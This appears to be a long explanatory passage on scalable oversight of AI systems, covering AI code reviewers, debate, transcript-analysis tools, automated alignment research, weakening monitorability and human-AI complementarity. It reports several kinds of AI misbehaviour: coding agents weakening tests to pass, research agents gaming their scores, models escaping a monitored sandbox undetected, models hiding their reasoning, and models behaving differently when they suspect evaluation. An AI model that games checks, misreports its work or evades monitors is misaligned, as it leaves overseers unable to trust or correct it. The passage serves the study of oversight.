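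CriticGPT's successor works on whole projects. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that an AI reviewer now examines every pull request in OpenAI's internal code. In a written account with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use.

Most earlier systems received only the diff (the lines that a change adds or removes) and perhaps some of the surrounding code. The new reviewer can read the whole repository (all of the project's files) and run the code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model this access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

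Access to the rest of the code should help a reviewer find more real problems and raise fewer false ones. For example, a change to payment code might store refunds as positive numbers, which looks fine in the diff but breaks a monthly report that expects negative ones. Only a reviewer that can open the report's code will notice. A reviewer that sees only the diff may also complain that a permission check is missing when another file already performs it.

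The team also made the reviewer hold back some of its findings. A comment is worth posting, on their account, when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the company would lose three hours to a real bug, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. If a comment has a 60% chance of being correct, posting it saves an expected 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9 hours, so the assistant should post it. At a 20% chance, the expected saving is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.7 hours, so it should not. But if the company would lose 100 hours to the bug, posting even the 20% comment saves an expected 18.7 hours. The rule therefore favours reporting a doubtful finding when the possible damage is large.

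Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) over recall (the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports). They accepted missing a few more bugs because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions that developers leave on comments are positive.

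Those reactions show that developers find the comments useful, which matters for a tool they could ignore. The reactions are weaker evidence that the comments are correct. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the reviewer, and Trębacz says even they found it very hard to tell whether a comment was right about code they did not maintain. Trębacz had the same trouble with familiar code, and more than once needed an hour to discover that a comment that had looked wrong was right. A code change is better evidence than a thumbs-up because it takes more effort, though developers often have Codex make the change for them.

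Neither measure covers the bugs that the reviewer missed, and Anthropic's figures for its own product do not either. Trębacz and colleagues do report that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know. But they give no figure, and improvements in the agents that write the code could also explain the drop.

### When the critic finds nothing

A reviewer can confirm a fault in the refund code with a single order, but no single order can show that the code is free of faults. When the critic reports no flaws, the reviewer therefore has no specific place to check. An empty list of comments is still evidence that the code is sound, but its strength depends on how often the critic catches real flaws, which the reviewer can't tell from the list. With the strict filter described earlier, which caught 80% of faulty changes, about one in 44 of the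 changes that passed was faulty. If it had caught only 30%, about one in 13 would have been.

To find out which kind of critic they have, the payment team would have to plant faults and count how many the critic reports. Even then, it may catch real faults at a different rate. McAleese and colleagues note that the bugs their contractors planted were quite different from the mistakes models make naturally.

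A model's critiques can also omit flaws that the model has some ability to detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their model could pick the better of two summaries with how well its critiques revealed which was better. The model was better at picking than at criticising, and larger models did not close the gap. The model may have used clues such as writing style, which reveal little about any particular flaw. But its critiques evidently left out some of what it had learned about bad summaries.

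A critic that reports only the findings it is most confident in, as OpenAI's reviewer does, is more pleasant to work with, but when it reports no problems, that is weaker evidence that the work is sound. Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer for verification and might assume that code is safe to deploy once it gives a thumbs-up.

The payment team could ask its assistant to make claims that someone can check instead of saying nothing. The assistant might report that it traced all fourteen calls to the refund function and ran 40 test orders, and attach the results. The reviewer can repeat a few of those orders and look for important cases that the assistant left out. This shows the reviewer what nobody has examined, though it doesn't prove that the code is sound.

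### Splitting the judgement into parts

An assistant can divide the question of whether the payment change is safe into smaller ones. Does the refund arithmetic follow company policy? Can anyone trigger a refund without permission? What happens to an order if the bank's system fails halfway through? An AI answers each question and gives supporting evidence. The reviewer checks the answers and combines them into a verdict.

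Splitting the work into parts works if each part is easier to judge than the whole and the parts together cover the whole. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of parts. If a reviewer judges twenty parts with a 95% chance of getting each one right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is only 36%. At 99% per part, it is 82%.

Researchers have proposed using decomposition to train models as well as to review their work. In amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits up a question that is too hard for the current model and gives the pieces to several copies of it. The person then combines the copies' answers into one that should be better than the model's own. Developers train the model to produce answers of that quality without splitting up the question. The person uses the improved model on the pieces of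 a harder question, and the cycle repeats.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies a similar idea to evaluation. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided, such as critiquing short programs, by rating whether its critiques are valid. With that assistant's help, they rate something harder, such as the programs themselves, and use those ratings to train an AI to write better programs. They can then train further assistants in the same way, including ones that criticise critiques.

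McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of this process and did not know whether it would work for further steps. Trębacz suggests that developers' responses to OpenAI's reviewer could provide some of the training signal. That would make the difficulty of judging comments very important, because a later assistant would be trained on the developers' mistakes.

Both methods fail when the helper task is as hard to judge as the original. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Answering that raises complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change, so a hard part remains however many times someone divides the problem.

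Software has problems like this too. Suppose a customer's refund request and the company's automatic refund arrive at the same moment. The code that handles each may be correct on its own, but whether the customer gets paid twice depends on how the two interact. Answering a question about that interaction takes nearly as much knowledge of the system as judging whether the change is safe. If the assistant leaves that question out, the reviewer may approve every item on the list without anyone having considered the interaction.

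### Debate between two models

An ordinary critic has no particular reason to keep looking for flaws, but developers can give it one by making it compete in a debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

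One AI argues that the payment change is safe to merge, and the other argues that it is not. Each debater should choose its strongest point and attack the weakest point in the other's case, so the reviewer can check the claim that decides the dispute without having to consider everything that matters about the change.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so the best strategy in training is to be honest.

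They illustrate the claim with a problem about counting prime numbers, and the same method works on refunds. Suppose one debater states the total that the new code would have refunded on 1,048,576 past orders, and the other says the figure is wrong. The first must then give a separate total for each half of the orders. If the two don't add up to the original figure, the first debater loses. If they do add up but the original figure was false, the total for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. The debaters then divide that half in the same way, and after twenty rounds only one order remains. The reviewer has done twenty additions and checked one refund.

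Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to show how far this could go. They model the judge as a program that can do only a modest amount of work, H. The simplest kind of oversight can settle questions of the form "there is an answer *x* that passes the check", or ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), where *q* is the question. These problems make up the class NP. A debate with one reply can settle

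∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that there is an answer *x* that survives every possible objection *y*. With enough rounds and perfect players, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins a long board game.

When a critic raises no objection, the ∀*y* in the formula remains unproved. Debate addresses this by adding an opponent that would win by stating an objection, so its silence is better evidence that none exists than silence from an assistant with nothing to gain.

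It falls short of proof because real opponents are imperfect. In the refund example, the opponent can always tell which half is false by calculating the true totals, but many arguments can't be checked this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a false step so well that its opponent can only guess where it is. For example, a debater might present a forty-step argument that two refunds can never collide. Its opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to show the reviewer which step fails.

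The subject of the debate can also affect whether the correct answer wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer. Deciding whether a refund function works is closer to solving the equations, while deciding whether the company should have built it this way is closer to choosing a restaurant.

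### Experiments on debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier studies in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to QuALITY questions. In its own experiment, the debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and debaters quoted from a story that the judge could not see. Under those conditions, judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

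Some of debate's success may have come from finding evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the story. The debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the right passages, which an assistant could do without an opponent. A code reviewer has access to all of the code, so experiments in which the debaters have no text hidden from the judge are more relevant to code review.

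Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims offers some of the best evidence for debate with human judges, although its debaters could cite reference sources. Half of the 68 judges accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and slipped from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancy sessions. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, whom consultancy made less accurate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the gap between their results was small enough to be chance.

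In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no special access to the answers. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, but went from 51% to 49% with a single consultant.

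The gain is less impressive than it looks. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers had chosen participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group started below 50%. If everyone in that group had forgotten their beliefs and guessed, accuracy would have risen by nine points, more than half of the sixteen-point gain. The final score of 58% is also far too low for deciding whether to release payment software.

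Carro and colleagues raised accuracy on the same debates from 46% to 65% by combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before deciding did not help. Confidence was also informative by itself, as the 28% of judgements that people were surest of were right 75% of the time.

Debate has helped AI judges less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with a critic free to agree or disagree with each answer. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, and judges in those three accepted fewer wrong answers.

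In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges was human. But it makes sense for a code reviewer to check the critic's objections, because a reviewer gains little from an objection without looking at the code it refers to.

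Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the answer and the critic's first response, and the judges did just as well. So for code, a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit of debate with fewer steps. Rebuttals could still matter in training, which this experiment did not cover, because a critic whose false claims are rebutted could learn not to invent bugs.

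Researchers have begun to test debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the ratings. Models trained through debate less often earned high ratings without doing the task properly, a failure called reward hacking. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence of its kind. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Extending debate training to tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically is still an open problem.

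## How an assistant helps people investigate a whole system

Suppose a reviewer on the payment team notices that the coding agent edited a test in the same change that made the test pass. The reviewer can judge whether that edit was legitimate, but can't tell from one change whether the agent tends to weaken tests it can't pass, how often it does so, or what triggers it. The team needs to know this before deciding what the agent may work on and how closely to watch it.

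The evidence is spread over many transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and did while working. A single collection in Docent, a transcript-analysis tool built by the research organisation Transluce, can contain 400 million tokens (word fragments). That is roughly 300 million words, which would take one person about ten working years to read. Even a collection this large may contain no example of the behaviour if the agent never encountered the situation that would provoke it.

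### From a worry to a set of cases

An investigation starts with a person's concern, such as "the agent cheats on tests". That is too vague to search for, because some changes to tests are legitimate, such as deleting a test for a discontinued feature, and others are cheating, such as loosening a test so that a wrong refund passes. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, points out that people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Docent turns an intuitive description of a behaviour into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows that behaviour. Along the way, it shows the user examples from the transcripts and has them pick the ones they meant. Experienced engineers can then correct the rubric, which takes far less work than reading the transcripts.

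Next, the assistant generates situations that could trigger the behaviour. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train models called investigator agents to do this. The investigator writes a situation, the overseen system responds, and the investigator receives a reward if the response meets the rubric. For the coding agent, the investigator might learn to write tasks with a failing test, an impatient manager and no honest way to finish on time.

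Rare behaviours are hard to find like this. If the agent misbehaves in one run out of 100,000, the investigator almost never earns a reward and has nothing to learn from. Transluce's remedy adds a proposal model, which writes examples of the behaviour, and uses them to calculate a lower limit on how likely the overseen system is to show it. A simple limit of this kind is

log P(behaviour) ≥ average of [log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)],

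where *y* is an example of the behaviour, *q*(*y*) is the probability that the proposal model writes it, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the overseen system does. If the proposal model always wrote the same example, the limit would simply be the overseen system's probability of producing that example. The investigator can now learn from near misses. A situation that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million earns a better score, although a few thousand ordinary runs would probably show nothing in either case.

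The team then runs the agent many times in the situations the investigator found, changing one feature at a time to learn which features matter. They might find that the agent weakens tests just as often without the impatient manager, but hardly ever when the instructions allow it to report failure.

When an assistant uses the rubric to search the resulting transcripts, people need to know how much it misses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests of AI models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor could still miss some cheating, so AISI treated the monitor's counts as lower limits.

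The payment team could do the same. Say the search flags 40 transcripts and people confirm that 30 of them show the behaviour. If the search also found 15 of 20 cases that the team already knew about, it catches about three quarters of cases, and the true number of transcripts showing the behaviour is probably nearer 40 than 30. It could be higher, because the cases people already know about tend to be the easy ones to find.

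Finally, the assistant sorts the confirmed cases into groups, such as tests the agent loosened and tests it skipped, and links each case to the step in the transcript where it happened. A person can then open a few cases from each group and read what the agent did. As with a critique of a single change, checking a case takes minutes, even if finding it took thousands of runs.

None of this shows how often the behaviour happens in real work, which also depends on how common such situations are. Suppose the agent weakens a test in 30% of runs where it faces an unfixable failure and a deadline. If one real task in 500 meets those conditions, the agent will weaken a test in about 0.06% of tasks. At ten tasks a day, that is about once every eight working months. If one task in ten meets them, it will happen about every three days. Schwettmann treats the likelihood of each situation as a separate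 measurement, made from real user data where available and otherwise with realistic simulated users.

### Why build specialised assistants

The payment team could ask an ordinary chatbot to do all of this, but Transluce argues that ordinary chatbots will not be enough. They will become better than people at oversight only when AI in general does, and by then the systems they oversee will be just as capable. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model will do some tasks well but be bad at helping people check them. Transluce wants to train models specifically for oversight, so that their ability at it can improve faster than their other abilities.

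The argument depends on a supply of training data. AI has improved fastest where data is plentiful or a computer can check the answers, and Transluce thinks oversight has both. Overseers want to know what a system did, what it could do, and why, and they can ask this about its outputs, internal workings or training data. Many of these questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a case where a coding assistant inserts malicious code. Each confirmed case can then serve as a training example.

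In its clearest demonstration, Transluce trained a model to describe neurons, the small units inside a network that become active on some inputs and not others. This explainer model is given text on which a neuron was active and writes a description, such as "dates in legal documents". A second model is given only the description and predicts where the neuron will be active on other text. The closer the prediction is to the neuron's real activity, the higher the description scores. Transluce used these scores to select good descriptions and trained the explainer on them. The explainer, a version of the small open model Llama-8B, outperformed GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger.

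The same test works on descriptions written by people, because it scores predictions and ignores style. Transluce compared human and model descriptions, and when its researchers spot-checked them by hand, the higher-scoring ones seemed better, which is reassuring, though the check was informal. An explainer can also raise its score by writing in whatever way suits the predicting model, and Transluce thinks this probably happens. The descriptions still helped Transluce work out why so many models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

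A small specialised model is also cheap enough for people outside the big laboratories to build. They could then investigate a system without its developer's conflict of interest.

The claim that answers are easy to check is the weak point, because it is hard to check for a method of cheating that fools expert programmers or for deliberate underperformance on safety research. Transluce hopes that properties like these can be broken down into simpler ones that someone can verify. That may work for some of them, but breaking down the problem did not help with the two colliding refunds.

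It is also unclear what developers should do with the findings. If they train the overseen system until the assistant stops finding faults, the system may have learned either to behave well or to misbehave in ways the assistant can't detect. Using the assistant only for audits trains the system less directly to evade detection, but the findings then do less to improve the system.

### Handing over the research

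An assistant that can design situations and run them can also do research on oversight methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model supplies the training answers for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for human overseers, and the strong model for a future AI that is more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

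(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% with correct answers but 65% with the weak model's answers, the result is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. People gave each copy a vague starting direction and provided computing tools, a shared forum and a server that returned scores. The copies proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments, interpreted the results and decided what to try next. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

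That score somewhat overstates how well the methods work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they were effectively tuning their methods on the test. On new kinds of task, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, and they tried only one method.

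People also had to check how the agents earned their scores. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging, picked lucky runs, or worked out hidden answers from changes in the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions made little difference unless the limit was very strict.

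Checking the honest methods was easier. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect checking to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest also training agents to produce work people can follow. For now, they think the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing tests agents can't game.

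### Research without a score

Weak-to-strong supervision suited automation because success could be measured with a single number. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe has no such measure, and that automating it could mislead people even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. Researchers cannot measure this directly, because that would mean letting the agent loose where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much those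 reveal. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and experts can reasonably disagree. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is also a fuzzy task, but it is easy to supervise. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong.

Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the problem, because those questions can be fuzzy too. One might be how relevant an experiment is if it used a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A wrong answer can spoil the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the smaller questions are easier to judge in this kind of research.

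The answers then have to be combined. In one example, an agent produces ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the ten together bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is false and the papers are therefore worthless. If the theory is false, the probability of scheming is still 50%, which adds five percentage points to the overall risk. That risk is therefore about 5%, roughly fifty times the first estimate, even though none of the ten papers contains a mistake.

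Human researchers also share assumptions and make bad judgements, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. And agents produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry. Reviewers could ask an agent to select the few papers that matter most, but then they would be relying on its judgement.

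In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety researchers cannot count on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

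This argument describes a possible failure but doesn't show how likely it is. The calculation about the ten papers also suggests a partial remedy, since an overseer can ask what all the papers assume and test that assumption first. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that nobody will know about some of the links, and I see no way to rule that out by inspection. They propose testing whether agents can correctly combine linked evidence on research questions with known answers.

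Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, come closest to answering this concern. They acknowledge the danger and study cases where it is smallest: ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these failures out of small open models. The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

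Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on. Chen and colleagues say the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The study's precautions may be more useful to an overseer than the scores. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change once the results came in. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. A later search of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. The search relied on the same model as the agents,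 so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

This does little to answer the objection from Bowkis and colleagues. Someone still has to judge whether a deception benchmark measures the kinds of deception that would matter in use, and no benchmark exists for a failure nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues list both problems as limitations of their work.

### Systems that are harder to investigate

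An investigation also depends on the overseen system leaving readable evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, finds that today's oversight relies on features of current AI that may not last. The most informative of these is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. An investigator who reads that the agent loosened a test "to get this merged" learns the agent's stated reason, which the edit alone doesn't show.

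Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. For example, developers might adopt designs in which models reason or store memories without text. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems.

By December the outlook was worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. One of these weakening properties is systems' need to write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics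 problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not what they wrote. One was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

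If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have to look inside them, as Transluce does by examining neurons. Taylor and colleagues consider such methods a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to replace the written reasoning that may be lost. Developers have begun to use the simplest of these methods in products, but the more advanced ones remain experimental.

When an investigation uses constructed situations, the system may also notice that they are constructed. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this by adding one line to a task that tempted models to take a shortcut, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent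 behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its score, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. That may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed that behaviour was what mattered.

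For the payment team, a low rate of weakened tests in constructed tasks could therefore mean that the agent rarely weakens tests, or that it guessed what the team was looking for. The team can check by applying the same rubric to transcripts of the agent's real work, matched as closely as possible to the constructed tasks. If the rates differ, the rate from real work is the better guide to how the agent ordinarily behaves. It is little help in predicting behavior in situations the agent has not yet met, which the team constructed the tasks to study.

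## When a person and an AI together judge better than either alone

Suppose the payment team's reviewers judge 70% of code changes correctly on their own and 80% when they can see an AI's analysis, while the AI alone judges 90% correctly. The analysis helps the reviewers, but the team would make half as many mistakes if it left the reviewers out and accepted the AI's verdicts.

Complementarity is a stricter standard than helping the reviewers. A person and an AI achieve it when

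accuracy together > the higher of (accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the AI alone).

In this example, the pair would have to score above 90%. Researchers often use "augmentation" for the weaker claim that the pair does better than the person alone. Augmentation is enough if the law or the company's rules require a person to decide, because the AI then can't make the decision alone.

People who chatted with a model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment outperformed both the model alone and unaided people, though there were only four of these participants per task. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques help people spot planted flaws, but they compared people who had critiques only with people who had none, so the finding doesn't show that a person and a model together outperform the model alone.

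### The average experiment

On average, experiments have found augmentation without complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores,

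with a small correction for small samples. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, that shortfall puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better source's results.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. One research team, for example, used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

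The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creative work such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Most oversight tasks, such as accepting or rejecting a code change, are decisions, the kind of task where combinations did worse. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

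These averages may slightly understate how well the combination does against the better of the person or the AI alone. An experiment measures both with some error, and the better score is more likely to be the one inflated by chance. The combination is then compared with a standard that is too high, especially when the two scores are close. This would not explain a loss as large as 0.54.

The pattern holds with newer AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October run covered 420 papers. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, combinations did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the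 division of labour may not be the cause. The agents may also have made errors that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

An average effect does not show whether the person had anything to add. If the person is right only where the AI is also right, no way of combining their judgments can improve on the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people had anything to add on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI oversight. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a model's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Others were factual questions, or asked which of two replies a user had preferred.

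The researchers recruited 416 raters and collected three judgements of each item without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer of the three counted as the verdict of a human committee. The main AI for comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but not on the same items:

| Share of all items | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
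|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because on those items the human answer would correct the AI. The 15.5% is the risk, because there the human answer would replace a correct one. In symbols,

opportunity Ω = Pr(human right and AI wrong),

risk *R* = Pr(human wrong and AI right).

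Routing means choosing, for each item, whether the human's or the AI's answer counts. A perfect router would choose a correct answer whenever either source had one, and would score

Pr(AI right) + Ω = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

A perfect router beats the better single source by the smaller of the opportunity (Ω) and the risk (*R*), which is 12.7 points here. A real router beats the AI alone only if it picks the human on more opportunity items than risk items.

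The final measure is human accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, which is 12.7 ÷ 34.7, or about 37%. If human and AI mistakes were unrelated, it would be 62.5%, the same as on everything else. The opportunity would then be 21.7%, and the perfect router would score 87.0%. The actual opportunity is nine points smaller because items that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

The ceiling of 78.0% also exaggerates what people contribute, because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's mistakes. With an AI that is wrong 34.7% of the time, the coin's opportunity would be about 17%, which is higher than that of the human committees. No real router could turn that into a gain, because it couldn't tell from an item whether the coin was right. An opportunity is useful only if there is some sign of when the person is right.

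Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that left room for improvement. They looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected one on detecting backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. A team that reviews code may have an opportunity much smaller than 12.7%.

### Why people and AI make different mistakes

In Shi and colleagues' data, combining two models would have worked less well than combining a model with a committee of three people, though the payment team might prefer a second model because it is cheaper. Shi and colleagues used a correlation, φ, to measure how closely two sources' results matched. It is 0 if the sources' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. It was 0.41 for human committees and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the items kept for testing, a perfect router between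 the two models would have scored 74.9%. A perfect router between the human committee and either model would have scored at least 78.1%, even though the committee was less accurate than both models.

Shi and colleagues do not establish the cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, explain part of it by showing how often models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and in a larger set of open models, so did those with the same architecture or a similar size.

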